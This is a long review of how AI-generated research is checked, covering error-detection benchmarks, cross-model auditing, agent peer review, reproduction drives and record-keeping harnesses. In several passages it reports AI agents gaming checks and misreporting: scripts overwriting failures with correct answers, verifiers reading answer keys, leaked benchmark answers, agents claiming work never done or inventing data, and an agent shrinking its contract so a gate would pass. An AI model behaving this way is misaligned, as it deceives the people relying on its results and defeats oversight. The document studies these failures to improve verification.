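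No one has yet tested whether people who work with 2026 agents miss fewer major errors. A current agent can read a whole project and compare the code with the article, so it might point out errors that ChatGPT missed in 2024. But an agent that almost always reproduces the table could also make people less inclined to inspect the code themselves. A new experiment could keep Brodeur and colleagues' design, with undisclosed errors and a human-only arm, but it would need more teams. The original had about 35 per arm, too few to determine whether assistance reduced the number of major errors a team found by 0.3 or by 1.7.

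## Automated checkers tested on known errors

An agent can reproduce a published table exactly and still miss a mistake in the analysis behind it. To test whether a verifier detects such mistakes, researchers can plant errors in sound work or collect work that has failed some other test. The verifier reads each item without seeing the answer key, and the researchers measure the share of faulty items it flags (its recall) and the share of sound items it flags (its false-positive rate).

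Researchers also have to decide what counts as a correct detection, because a verifier can flag a faulty paper for the wrong reason. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests whether models can locate an error in a scientific paper as well as identify it.

### CRED: errors in policy papers

Between January and April 2026, the Autonomous Policy Evaluation (APE) project at the University of Zurich used AI to generate 1,000 economics papers, each estimating the effect of a policy such as a tax or a subsidy. Paying experts to check them all would have cost too much, so the project needed automated verifiers and a way to tell which ones to trust. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) presents a benchmark for judging such verifiers, called CRED (Classification of Research Errors and Defects).

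CRED starts from a codebook that classifies the errors a policy evaluation paper could contain. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott do not claim that the codebook, now at version 0.92, covers every error, and they expect to keep revising it. A CRED score therefore measures how well a verifier finds the kinds of error in the codebook, and may be a poor guide to how well it finds other kinds.

They give the example of a paper that claims to have downloaded data from the US Census Bureau, run a particular kind of regression, and found an effect of 15 percentage points with a p-value of 0.02. A verifier can check each claim. Some checks need only arithmetic. An effect of 15 points with a p-value of 0.02 implies a standard error of about 6.4. If the paper's table gave a standard error of 10, the p-value should have been about 0.13. Others, such as confirming that the data came from the Census Bureau,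 require access to the files.

Recall on the benchmark has risen quickly. Around March 2025, the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before they answer, found about 30% of the errors. By February 2026, the best models found five in six, and in July, Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%.

That 99% applies to papers with a single planted error. In a separate test on papers with two errors, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that recall was lower, possibly because a verifier concentrates on the more obvious error and misses the other. Real papers can easily contain several errors. Even a verifier that found each error independently 99% of the time would find every error in only about 90% of papers with ten errors (0.99¹⁰).

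The two-error test covers 18 configurations, compared with 80 in the main test, and does not yet include every new model. Another test reruns ten configurations, because a verifier that finds an error in one run may miss it in the next. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found the verifiers' confidence scores too poorly calibrated for people to rely on them and review only the doubtful findings. If the scores were well calibrated, findings with a confidence of 90% would be right nine times out of ten.

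Precision was measured on a different model, Codex 5.5 high, which had the best recall when it was chosen. An expert judged whether its findings were valid. The result cannot be assumed to hold for Codex 5.6 Sol, because a newer model could reach higher recall partly by reporting more problems, including false ones.

The lowest cost of reaching 50% recall also fell about 90-fold in a year, and the lowest cost of reaching 20% recall fell more than 400-fold in eight months. Combinations of several models, mostly open-weight ones, were especially good value.

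### CrossAudit: bugs that survived the tests

A second project, from November 2026, reports much lower recall. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) tests CrossAudit, in which one model writes code or a report and a model from a different company audits it. An AI agent designed and ran the studies, and Dong is the only author.

CrossAudit first runs deterministic checks, which are fixed programs that always give the same result for the same files. Such a check might confirm that every input file exists or that every quantity has a unit. The auditing model then reads the work and grades each problem it finds as either a blocker or advice. If a deterministic check fails, the system blocks the work regardless of what the model finds. If only the model flags a problem, the user's settings determine whether the system blocks the work or refers it to a person.

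The first experiment used short Python functions from two standard benchmarks. A typical task had 41 words of instructions and a six-line solution. Claude Haiku 4.5 attempted each of 540 tasks twice. It could see some of the tests its code had to pass, but a larger set was hidden. Of the 1,080 programs, 60 failed the visible tests, 910 passed everything, and 110 passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones. Those 110 were the faulty items. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra audited them and 150 of the 910 programs that had passed everything.

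The auditor flagged 10.7% of the faulty programs in a single reading, on average. After eight readings, it had flagged 30.0% of them at least once, along with 16.0% of the correct ones. Eight independent readings, each with a 10.7% chance of catching each fault, would have caught about 60% (1 − 0.893⁸). The actual share was lower because the auditor mostly flagged the same programs each time. The eighth reading still added 1.93 percentage points, so more readings would probably have raised recall a little further, with more false alarms.

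Using different models caught more faulty programs but also flagged more correct ones. Twenty readings by models from three families caught 48.2% of the faulty programs and flagged 36.0% of the correct ones. Four readings by GPT-6 Astra did about as well as eight by GPT-5.6 Terra, catching 32.7% of the faulty programs and flagging 10.7% of the correct ones.

These figures count a faulty program as caught if the auditor called anything in it a blocker, even if it misdiagnosed the fault. Some catches may therefore be luck, particularly since the auditor also flagged about one correct program in six.

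### Why 99% and 30% do not conflict

The two evaluations used very different errors. CRED covers recognised kinds of research error, while the 110 faulty programs had already passed the visible tests. Those tests caught another 60 faulty programs before the audit. Together, the tests and the auditor caught 93 of the 170 faulty programs, or 55%.

Some of the faults may also have been impossible to find from the material the auditor received. For example, instructions might ask for a function that returns the largest number in a list without saying what it should do with an empty list. A program that returns 0 would fail a hidden test that expects an error message, but nothing in the instructions rules out 0. Models from the first three families never flagged 57 of the faulty programs. Two AI raters agreed that the instructions for 44 of those did not determine the answer that the hidden tests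 required. One rater was the agent that ran the studies, and no person checked the ratings, so the exact number is uncertain.

Dong cites a 2025 paper by Luo and colleagues in which an AI auditor detected faults in automated research projects far better when it had each project's code and logs as well as its paper.

The threshold for flagging matters too, as a comparison between GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 4.6 shows. Each read the same programs eight times.

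| Auditor | What counts as a flag | Faulty programs flagged | Correct programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Blockers only | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Blockers only | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Any finding | 34.5% | 19.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Any finding | 59.1% | 34.0% |

Sonnet appears to catch very few bugs under the first rule but has the higher recall under the second, because it commented on many of the faulty programs but rarely called a problem a blocker. Neither row shows which model is better at finding bugs, since their false-positive rates differed under both rules. Sonnet's settings also made its repeated readings nearly identical, so repetition helped it less.

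An instruction can also shift the threshold for flagging a program. Dong added one sentence to GPT-5.6 Terra's rulebook, telling it to "find what the visible tests do not cover". In the main comparison, recall rose by 30.9 percentage points, and the share of correct programs flagged rose by 20.7 points. After one round of revision, the share of programs that passed the hidden tests was 5.4 points higher with the new rule, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.9 to 12.1, so it is less clear that the rule improved the code.

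### Rewording the task

The wording of the task had an even larger effect on false alarms in scientific code. Dong used SciCode, a benchmark that divides research problems from 16 scientific fields into steps, each with numerical tests written by scientists. Claude Haiku 4.5 again wrote the code, and GPT-5.6 Terra read 81 faulty and 150 correct programs eight times each, without seeing any tests.

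In the first version, the task description began with the whole research problem, although each program had to carry out only one step. The auditor sometimes flagged a correct program for not solving the whole problem. Dong then rewrote the description to name the step as the deliverable, moved the research problem to the end as background, and instructed the auditor not to fault the program for earlier steps. The programs stayed the same.

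| | Original wording | Reworded task |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty programs flagged (recall) | 71 of 81 (87.7%) | 59 of 81 (72.8%) |
| Correct programs flagged | 103 of 150 (68.7%) | 54 of 150 (36.0%) |
| Share of flags that were on faulty programs | 41% | 52% |

The new wording removed 49 false alarms but also lost 12 hits. Some of those 12 may not have been real detections, because an auditor that objects to every unfinished problem will flag faulty programs for that reason too. The fall in recall is also less certain than the fall in false alarms, since it was not significant in one of the two statistical tests (p = 0.0625).

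With the new wording, a single reading flagged an average of 61.7% of the faulty programs and 19.8% of the correct ones. Seven more readings raised the share of faulty programs flagged by 11 percentage points and the share of correct programs flagged by 16. Whether the extra readings are worthwhile depends on how much harm an error would do and how much time people have to investigate flags.

The labels in this test are not fully reliable either. Dong cites an expert audit of SciCode that found contradictory instructions and tests strict enough to reject correct solutions, so some of the programs labeled faulty may be correct.

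### Fixed programs and models catch different errors

Dong's next test compared the auditor with deterministic checks on scientific results. Each item contained a program, its inputs, a log of the run, a file of results, and a short report. For every number, the report named the source file and quoted from it, and a fixed program checked that they matched. Dong made one clean and one faulty version of each of 74 items.

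The deterministic checks caught all 49 faulty versions in which the files contradicted one another. In the other 25, the log, the results file and the report all contained the same wrong value, which was either 1,000 times too large or off by 5%. The checks caught none of these, because they test only whether the files agree.

The model flagged 23 of the 25, usually by working out the answer from the code. In one case, it calculated that a measure of the difference between two probability distributions should be 1, while the report gave 1,000. Two of the 23 flags rested on wrong calculations, so 21 were sound. These programs were small enough for a model to work through without running them, and the method would be much less useful for a simulation that runs for a week.

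Rerunning the program is the more general way to catch an error repeated across the files. In this test, it missed four of the 74 faults, all involving results close to zero, where the comparison ignores very small differences. With the standard setting, for example, 0.000000000001 and a value 1,000 times larger count as equal. A rerun also misses errors in the code itself.

The data test used four tables from physics and engineering, on subjects such as concrete strength and aircraft wing noise. Dong cut them into 280 extracts of 120 rows, planted a fault in half of them, and supplied a card giving each column's meaning and unit. A validator, which is a fixed program written from the card, checked the extracts, and GPT-5.6 Terra read each one four times.

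| | Faulty extracts flagged (of 140) | Clean extracts flagged (of 140) |
|---|---|---|
| Validator | 92 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65 | 4 |
| Either one | 112 | 4 |

The model flagged 20 faulty extracts that the validator had missed, and in 18 of them it identified the planted fault. Finding these faults mostly required knowing what the numbers meant. One row gave a material's average atomic radius as 1.6 picometres, but another column gave the range of its three atoms' radii as 135 picometres. The largest radius must then be at least 135 picometres and the average at least 45, so 1.6 is impossible. The planted fault was that the value had been converted to ångströms.

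The model caught none of the 20 extracts with duplicated rows, and none of the 20 in which Dong had shuffled the column that the data are meant to predict. Shuffling leaves every value and the column's average unchanged and destroys only the column's relationship with the other columns. A short calculation can reveal that loss, but a reader is unlikely to notice it.

The results depended heavily on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 67 of the 140 clean extracts, and in at least 48 of those it made a false claim about the file, such as a wrong number of rows. Row counts should therefore come from a fixed program rather than a model.

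### Errors in the answer key

GPT-5.6 Terra also flagged 12 of the 74 clean items in the test of scientific results, an apparent false-positive rate of 16%. Individual checks showed that eight of these flags were correct, because Dong had accidentally introduced real defects, such as a unit label that contradicted the documentation. The other four, 5% of the clean items, were mistakes by the auditor. The answer key for the general code had a similar problem on a smaller scale. Two of 20 flagged programs that had passed every hidden test gave different answers from the benchmark's own solution on inputs that the auditor had mentioned.

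*VeriLoop* (2026) also had to correct its answer key. It used 16 research projects written by AI agents to test another system that combines fixed checks with an auditing model. The fixed checks caught 71.4% of the defects, and OpenAI's Codex caught all of them without flagging any sound projects.

One of those sound projects was originally labeled "defective" for a supposedly invented confidence interval of 0.9965 to 0.9985 around a model's accuracy. Changing the label was justified, because the log recorded 25 errors in 10,000 cases, for which the standard formula gives exactly that interval, and the report had disclosed the method. Under the old label, though, Codex's pass would have counted as a miss and its recall would have been below 100%. A perfect score on 16 projects is also weak evidence of how Codex would do on others, especially since Codex wrote eight of the 16 itself.

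### What a flag or a pass is worth

A checker with high recall can still raise many false alarms. Dong mentions a 2026 study by Chelate and Heuer in which AI reviewers caught planted flaws in statistical workflows almost every time, but also flagged 17–50% of the correct scripts. The harm from false alarms depends on the base rate, which is the share of items that contain an error.

In an invented example, a verifier has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10%. It checks 1,000 journal papers, 50 of which contain a serious error, and 1,000 papers from an automated system, 800 of which contain one.

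| | Journal | Automated system |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty papers flagged | 45 | 720 |
| Sound papers flagged | 95 | 20 |
| Share of flags that are right | 32% | 97% |
| Faulty papers passed | 5 | 80 |
| Sound papers passed | 855 | 180 |
| Share of passes that are wrong | 0.6% | 31% |

The journal's editors can trust a pass but not a flag, and the reverse is true for the automated system's users. Raising recall to 99% would barely help the journal, because about two thirds of its flags would still be wrong. Cutting the false-positive rate to 1% would help much more, making about 83% of the flags right. The automated system would benefit more from higher recall. At 99%, eight faulty papers would pass instead of 80, and the share of passes that are wrong would fall to about 4%.

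A base rate of 80% is plausible for AI-written papers. Cowen (2026), in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*, quotes The Economist's report that an AI verifier found at least one severe error in 842 of the APE project's 1,000 papers.

Test sets often contain a far higher share of errors than ordinary work does, which makes flags look more reliable than they would be in use. In Dong's test of general code, 110 of the 260 programs were faulty, and 58% of the programs the auditor flagged were faulty. Those 110 were the only faulty programs among all 1,020 that passed the visible tests. If the auditor had checked all 1,020 and flagged correct programs at the same rate, it would have wrongly flagged about 146 programs in addition to the 33 faulty ones it caught, and only 18% of its flags would have been correct.

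*Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes AI tools for economic theory, points out that a verifier's failure to refute a claim does not show that the claim is correct. A proof will pass if the model that wrote it and the model that checks it both accept the same false lemma. Using models from different companies may make such shared mistakes less likely but cannot rule them out.

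## Automated checkers used on real research

New and published research has no answer key, so nobody can say how many errors a verifier missed. Each flag also needs confirmation before it counts as an error. This can come from running the code, from an expert in the field or from the paper's authors. Three projects in 2026 relied on these sources to very different degrees.

### Agents that checked one another

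A total of 936 agents from 35 laboratories spent twelve weeks in 2026 writing 936 studies, posting them on a shared server and reviewing one another's work. Ahmad, Schmidgall, Buehler and colleagues reported the experiment in a November preprint, *A Society of AI Scientists*, and Maier (2026) describes it in detail in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. People chose the topics and supplied the hardware and budgets, but under the rules the agents did the coding, debugging and editing. Most studies trained or examined open-weight language models with at most 14 billion parameters, so other agents could check the results by running the code.

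The agents kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers, about 2,050 per study, to the output files they came from. Agents also audited headline findings by recalculating them from the saved files, and reproduced every claim they tested. This confirms where the numbers came from, but not that the experiments were sound.

In the first laboratory to take part, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication, making 32 corrections in total, often within hours of posting a result. This is encouraging, but the count doesn't show how many errors stayed uncorrected. The agents also reported failures. Only 22.6% of all the studies reported support for their main hypothesis, whereas Islam and colleagues found no admission of a negative result in most of their agents' logs.

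The agents did worse at interpreting their numbers. They once plotted thousands of rate-limit errors, the replies a service sends when it refuses further requests, as a "collapse" of self-improvement. Of 552 abstracts that reported null results, 68% treated a non-significant result as proof of no effect. This is a mistake even when every number is right, so a ledger can't catch it. For example, if a study estimates an improvement of 5 points with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 12, the result is not significant, but the true improvement could still be 12 points.

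### Review with and without the code

In the final week, one laboratory founded a journal with AI referees. It handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, less than four cents each. The referees read only the text of a paper. They caught the known flaw in 11 of 16 flawed drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, so the objection was almost useless for telling flawed drafts from corrected ones.

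The referees objected to the corrected versions because the authors now disclosed the limitation. Some of these objections may have been fair criticism of the experiment, but they no longer pointed to a silent error. The agent that edited the journal concluded that text-only referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one".

The editor made this comparison possible partly by accident. When the referees stopped work because the journal had run out of credit, it read the code of three waiting submissions instead. Within 15 minutes it had found a gap between code and claim in all three:

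- One study's verifier looked up the answer key.
- Another study's prompt gave the model the functions that it was supposed to discover.
- In the last, a script overwrote failed attempts with the correct answer.

The editor posted a warning, and 100 seconds later another agent checked its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it and withdrew it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6% and the result was no longer statistically significant. Access to the code was enough, at least for faults this blatant, and the editor did not have to run anything. However, three submissions are too few to estimate how often the method works or raises a false alarm.

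Running code also helped determine which criticisms mattered. A guest editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the data the agents had deposited.

| Referees' label | Criticisms tested | Headline conclusion overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 156 | 77 (49%) |
| Minor | 120 | 24 (20%) |

Criticisms that referees labeled "major" overturned a conclusion more than twice as often as those labeled "minor," but half of the major ones left the conclusion standing. An author who ignored every minor criticism would have missed 24 of the 101 criticisms that overturned a conclusion. The scripts could test only the problems that referees raised, so other errors remained hidden. Many of the agents also ran on the same families of models, so they tended to miss the same kinds of errors.

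These findings cast doubt on the result that drew the most attention. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reported that the agents' research was more rigorous than that of humans. Two Gemini models had read agent studies and matched human preprints without the authors' names, and rated the agents' experimental rigour about two points higher on a ten-point scale. But these judges also read only the text. In a separate check, Maier reports, all 21 text-only judge configurations failed a simple test using text with its words scrambled. The agents' overall advantage also came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones.

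### The claim of 872 errors in astrophysics

In the same month, a widely shared post on X said that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026), by a computer scientist who works with astronomers, argues that many of these errors are the AI's, not the papers'.

The post said that the project had indexed about 150,000 papers, "audited" 50,000 and checked thousands more thoroughly. According to the project's website, most of the auditing was shallow:

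| Stage | Papers | What the project looked for |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | 50,269 | Wording typical of paper mills (businesses that sell fake papers), leftover chatbot text, text shared between papers, retractions and forgotten "to do" notes |
| Close reading | 659 | Errors in the science |

The screening found very little wrong, but it could not have detected a mistaken equation or a biased measurement. The project reported 872 major errors in the 659 papers it read closely, or about 1.3 per paper. These papers were the 200 most cited in the field and 459 that the project added later. Dividing the errors by all 50,000 papers would understate the reported rate as about one error per 57 papers. A rate of 1.3 per paper is possible, but it could also mean that the checker flags too much.

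Durrett's colleague Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist at the University of Virginia, examined a few of the findings about papers he knew. The first on the list concerned a 2015 paper by Ma, Hopkins and colleagues on the relation between a galaxy's mass and its metallicity, the share of its matter in elements heavier than helium. Astronomers infer metallicity from a galaxy's light using a calibration, and different calibrations give different values. The paper reported that its simulations matched the observed change in metallicity over cosmic time. According to Claude's finding, the match depended on mixing calibrations for galaxies at different distances.

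Torrey thought "simulations match observations" was perhaps generous but supported by the evidence. He did not consider it an error, "let alone a moderate one". He also criticised Claude's proposed "correct" claim for being barely readable and giving too much weight to one calibration. Astronomers generally avoid relying on a single calibration because each has known uncertainties. Torrey had no obvious reason to protect the paper, since he co-wrote another paper that critiques its claim.

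The fourth entry, which Durrett also takes up, concerns a 2018 paper by Hopkins, Wetzel and colleagues on how to simulate supernovae. When a star explodes in a simulation, the program has to share out the momentum among the neighbouring parcels of gas. The paper claimed that its method conserves momentum exactly, and Claude objected that a correction applied separately to each neighbour breaks this. Such a correction can break it in principle. Two pushes of +10 and −10 add up to zero, but if the first is doubled and the second tripled, they add up to −10. Whether this happens in the paper's method depends on the equations and on what "exact" means in the paper, so someone has to work through the algebra or run the code. No such calculation could settle the first entry, which depends on how close a match has to be before a paper may call it a match.

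Torrey chose papers he knew instead of drawing a random sample, so his examples cannot be used to estimate what share of the 872 findings is wrong. They suggest, however, that no specialist had reviewed the list carefully before the announcement, since a quick check was enough to reject the first entry. According to the post, most of the errors "are still uncorrected". That would be a serious criticism of the authors if the errors were real, but a paper without errors would also remain uncorrected.

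### Rerunning papers from a machine-learning conference

The third project tested papers by running their code. *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (Cheng, 2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, describes an audit that an unnamed American company published on 22 July 2026. The company had AI agents try to reproduce all 168 papers selected for talks at ICML, a machine-learning conference. Of these, 92 made at least five claims that the agents could check. The agents reproduced more than 40% of the claims in 34 papers and at least 80% in only eight.

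The article's opening turns this into 58 papers that can no longer be reproduced, which is too strong. Those 58 are the papers where the agents reproduced 40% of the claims or fewer. A paper with five claims, two of which the agents confirmed, would be among them. Cheng does add that a failed reproduction is very different from fraud, and it can have at least four causes:

| Cause | Example | What would help to identify it |
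|---|---|---|
| Missing files | The published code lacks a file it needs | Asking the authors for the file |
| Changed software | A package has a new version, or a model has gone offline | Restoring the original versions, if they still exist |
| The agent | It sets up the experiment wrongly or runs a smaller one | A second, independent attempt |
| The paper | The code does something different from what the paper describes | Comparing the two, then asking the authors |

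Four of the papers depended on models that are no longer available, so nobody can rerun their experiments, but this is not evidence that the original results were wrong. Other cases look more like faults in the papers. One paper presented its method's main advantage as training only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the figure for the trained model its authors released was 6.31%, about eight times as high. Another paper included a table showing how reliable its results were according to an AI judge, but the published code contained neither the judge nor any script that could produce the table.

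The agent's own mistakes are the hardest to separate from the rest. Suppose an agent reproduces a sound claim 70% of the time, its failures are independent, and each paper makes five sound claims. The agent will reproduce at least four of the five, and so reach the 80% mark, in only 53% of the papers. About 16% would end up in the group that the article calls irreproducible. An agent that succeeds 93.4% of the time, as Claude Code did on Alizadeh and colleagues' social science tasks, would reach the mark in 96% of the papers. Those tasks came from papers whose results people had already reproduced, and most needed far less computing than training a neural network. The audit's figures would be much easier to interpret if the company had also run its agents on machine-learning papers known to be reproducible.

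In a larger effort that summer, 1,221 people spent 19 days in July and August using coding agents to reproduce papers from the same conference. *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, written by Abid for the AI company Hugging Face, reports that they produced 6,816 logbooks covering 2,226 papers. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers, and 266 papers (12%) were reproduced in full. At least one claim was falsified or contested in 23% of the papers.

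Independent teams got conflicting results for 242 papers. Each team worked from the same paper, so the conflict must come from what the teams and their agents did, or from how the judge read their logbooks. The conflict rate among papers with more than one attempt was higher than the overall 11%, because only those papers can produce a conflict. Small budgets probably contributed. ICML 2026 Agent Repro's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026), the organisers' page, offered early participants $20 in computing credit and asked them to record any simplifications. An agent that trains a smaller model for a shorter time may miss an effect that appears only at full scale.

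### Confirming a flag

A successful rerun confirms that the code produces the reported number. When a rerun fails, someone usually has to investigate the cause. Rerunning code can't settle a dispute like the one over the galaxy simulations, which was not about the numbers.

Experts can judge what a result means, but they normally have time to check only a sample of the flags. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), experts examined 316 of the mistakes that a GPT-5-based checker had flagged in published AI papers, and confirmed 83.2% of them. If the astrophysics project had the same precision, about 146 of the 872 errors it flagged would be false alarms. The project's real precision could easily be lower, because the GPT-5 checker looked only for objective mistakes, such as a wrong equation, and not for matters of judgement.

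Even when a checker's precision is known, the number of mistakes it flags can mislead. The checker flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper across 2,500 papers, and Cheng reports that 99.2% had at least one. Only about 31% of the papers from the NeurIPS conference and 24% of those from ICLR had a flagged mistake that could affect how readers interpret the results. The checker also missed roughly 40% of real errors.

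*Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen published mathematics papers. The AI flagged a mistake in five of them, and Castillo-Ramirez, a mathematician at the University of Guadalajara, confirmed all five. Authors can sometimes confirm an error faster than anyone else, and one of the five was in his own 2023 paper, in a section with a calculation he had doubted for some time. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol found that the proof of one theorem described certain mathematical objects incorrectly. Five flags is a small sample, and a checker whose flags were right only 55% of the time would still get all five right about once in 20 tries. But each confirmation is strong, because the whole proof is on the page and a mathematician can check it line by line.

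Authors have more to add, since they may still have the missing files and know which version of the code they ran. They also have a reason to defend their work, so their reply is most useful when it includes something others can check. The paper that claimed to train 0.77% of a model's parameters may have been released with the wrong file. If so, its authors could settle the matter by publishing the right one and letting someone rerun it.

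## Standards and records for judging automated results

Many disputes over published results drag on because something is missing, such as a file, a software version or an explanation of what the original run did. Human researchers already have standards meant to prevent this, and an agent's work needs the same records and several more.

### What human research already asks for

Shared data and code can expose a faulty merge, a mislabelled variable or a method that differs from the paper. People who reproduce the published numbers can still miss such errors, as Brodeur and colleagues' teams often did. Sharing can't expose a mistake made before the earliest shared file was created, such as a data-cleaning error when researchers publish only the cleaned data.

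A record of the software environment, such as a lock file, helps readers identify results that depend on particular versions of programs and packages. For example, version 3.6.0 changed how R draws random samples, so the same script with the same seed can select different cases before and after the update.

Authors use reproducibility checklists to report what they did. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS introduced one in 2019 with questions about the number of runs, the settings tried and the computers used. REFORMS, a 2024 checklist for research that uses machine learning, also includes questions about data leakage. A checklist can reveal an omission or prompt an author to look for a mistake. But authors fill it in themselves, and readers can't tell from the checklist alone whether an answer is correct. Half of the agent-written papers in *Into the Unknown* reported work that was never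 done, so an agent's checklist answers need checking too.

Preregistration means depositing a dated plan in a public registry before the analysis. It lets readers detect a changed outcome, a dropped subgroup or an analysis chosen because it gave a better result. If an agent tests 20 independent outcomes at the usual 5% threshold and there is no real effect on any of them, the chance of at least one "significant" result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The agent can run those tests in minutes and report only the best result. The date on a plan doesn't show whether the agent had already explored the data, so checking that requires a log of its earlier work.

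### What an agent adds to the record

An agent makes decisions during the analysis, so its final code explains only part of the result. The rest of the record should cover at least six things:

| Item | What to record | A silent error it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Exact model, settings and harness | Results change because a company updated the model under the same name |
| Prompts | Every instruction and document the model received | The expected answer was in the prompt |
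| Tool calls | Each request and the full reply | A search returned only part of the data |
| Random choices | Seeds, data splits and sampling settings | The result holds for only one split |
| Failed runs | Every attempt and why it failed | An average leaves out the runs that crashed |
| Human approvals | Who approved which version, and when | The agent changed the plan after approval |

The record needs to include the code that the agent ran as well as the prompt that led to it, because a language model may write a different program the next time even if the seed was recorded.

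*Audit-Grade Harness for Agent-driven Scientific Computation Workflows* describes three recurring failures that a record of an agent's work can reveal. The agent may look up documentation but not use it in the code, invent plausible data after an outside source returns an error, or switch to a simpler method without disclosing it. The harness logs every action and runs tools in containers, which package a program with a fixed software environment. A verifier then checks the work in a fresh session, and users can choose a different model for this step.

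Detailed logs of automated research predate language models. Ding and colleagues point to the "Robot Scientist" program, which automated yeast experiments two decades ago and stored its hypotheses and their provenance in machine-readable form. Many current systems have less detailed published records.

### The run as the unit to reproduce

*Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) sets out a two-year plan for a network of automated laboratories. It argues that the natural unit to reproduce is the run itself rather than its result, because language models are unpredictable and a new attempt at the same question may not show what went wrong the first time.

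The record of a run should contain the plan, tool calls, data and model versions, human approvals and evaluation results. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues also want it to include the model's settings, the sources it retrieved and the hardware. Someone could then follow the original decisions and rerun the original code, even after the model is no longer available. Commercial products already log agents' prompts and tool calls, but Ferreira da Silva and colleagues consider it an open question what a scientific record must contain so that each decision can be traced to the data, tools and model behind it.

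A complete record of one run can still mislead if the agent ran the analysis 20 times and kept only the record of the best run. Reproducing the result may require repeating only that run, but readers also need to know how many others there were. The record also doesn't show whether another reasonable analysis would lead to the same conclusion.

A faithful record can also contain a wrong conclusion. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues discuss an automated laboratory that reported dozens of new compounds. Later analysis found that many were ordered versions of known materials, that the automated analysis of their structures fell below expert standards, and that one compound had leaked from the training data. The robots had not malfunctioned. Finding these errors took independent chemical analysis, because a log provides data for checking a conclusion but doesn't establish whether it is correct.

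### Provenance in three links

Records from different programs are easier to search if they use the same format. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, published one such format, PROV, in 2013. It has three basic categories: entities, such as files and numbers; activities, such as program runs; and agents. An "agent" in PROV is anyone or anything responsible for an activity, including a person or an organisation.

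Suppose a paper reports a mean income of 48,000. Three links could describe where the number came from:

1. The mean *was generated by* run 17.
2. Run 17 *used* version 3 of the survey file.
3. Run 17 *was associated with* a particular AI agent.

If the survey office later finds duplicated rows in version 3, a researcher can search for every run that used it and every number those runs generated. Without the links, someone would have to read every script. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues cite work that extends PROV to agents' prompts, replies and decisions, so people can follow an error from one agent to the next.

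The links don't show whether the calculation in run 17 was correct. They may also be wrong if the agent writes them itself, so the harness should create them automatically when a program opens or saves a file.

### EviBound: no evidence, no claim

A harness can also use records to limit what an agent may report. The one described in *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (Chen, 2025) accepts a task as complete only if recorded evidence passes two gates.

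Before the code runs, the agent writes a contract that names the run, the files it must produce and the measures it must log. A contract for training an image model might require three files and a validation loss between 0 and 5. The approval gate rejects contracts with missing fields or placeholders such as "TBD". Three agents must also approve the contract, each with a confidence of about 0.7 or more.

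After the run, the verification gate queries MLflow, a common program for logging machine-learning experiments. It checks that the run exists and finished, that the required files are present, and that the metrics fall within any ranges the contract specifies. An agent that fails gets at most two retries at each stage.

Chen tried three versions of the system on eight short tasks, once each, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

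| System | Tasks verified | The other tasks | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 0 of 8 | The agent claimed success on all eight | 24 minutes |
| Verification gate only | 5 or 6 of 8 (the paper gives both) | The gate rejected two | 28 minutes |
| Both gates | 7 of 8 | The approval gate blocked one | 26 minutes |

The prompt-only agent had instructions to reflect on and criticise its own work, but logging to MLflow was optional. Nobody could confirm its eight claims, though it may have completed some of the tasks without leaving the evidence that the test required.

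Chen reports a 25% "hallucination rate" for the verification gate alone and concludes that both gates are necessary. But the paper defines a hallucination as a task marked as a verified success without valid evidence, and the gate had rejected both tasks behind that figure. By that definition, the rate was zero with the verification gate alone and with both gates. This result was almost inevitable because the test relied on the same evidence that the gate required.

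The approval gate helped the agent repair weak contracts early, and both rejected tasks passed when it was in use. But one of those repairs lowered the standard. The agent had promised eight measures, but its code would log only five. After the gate rejected the contract, the agent cut the list to five and passed. EviBound also sends an agent back to revise its contract when a measure falls outside the allowed range. Unless a person reviews such changes, the agent can adjust the requirement to fit the result.

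EviBound checks that evidence exists, but not that it is correct. A loss calculated on the wrong data would pass if it fell within the accepted range. The number-tracing checker in *Beyond fabrication* compares a number with the words around it in the report, but EviBound's gates do not.

The running time was only two minutes, or 8.3%, longer than the prompt-only version's. In a breakdown elsewhere in the paper, approval takes 15% of the running time, verification 20% and retries 20%, which is hard to reconcile with an increase of 8.3%. Each task took only about three minutes, so neither the increase nor the breakdown is a good guide to the time added to a long experiment.

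### Study contracts: fixing the plan in advance

In EviBound, the agent proposes the terms on which the gates will judge it. Waks and Glocker (2026), in *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify*, propose study contracts that a person approves and the agent cannot edit afterwards. A contract fixes the question, data, methods to compare, measures, expected runs and required evidence. It also specifies which changes the agent may make without asking. Waks and Glocker set four rules:

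- The executed study must match the approved one. Software computes a digest, a short code that changes if a file changes, for each version of the plan and program.
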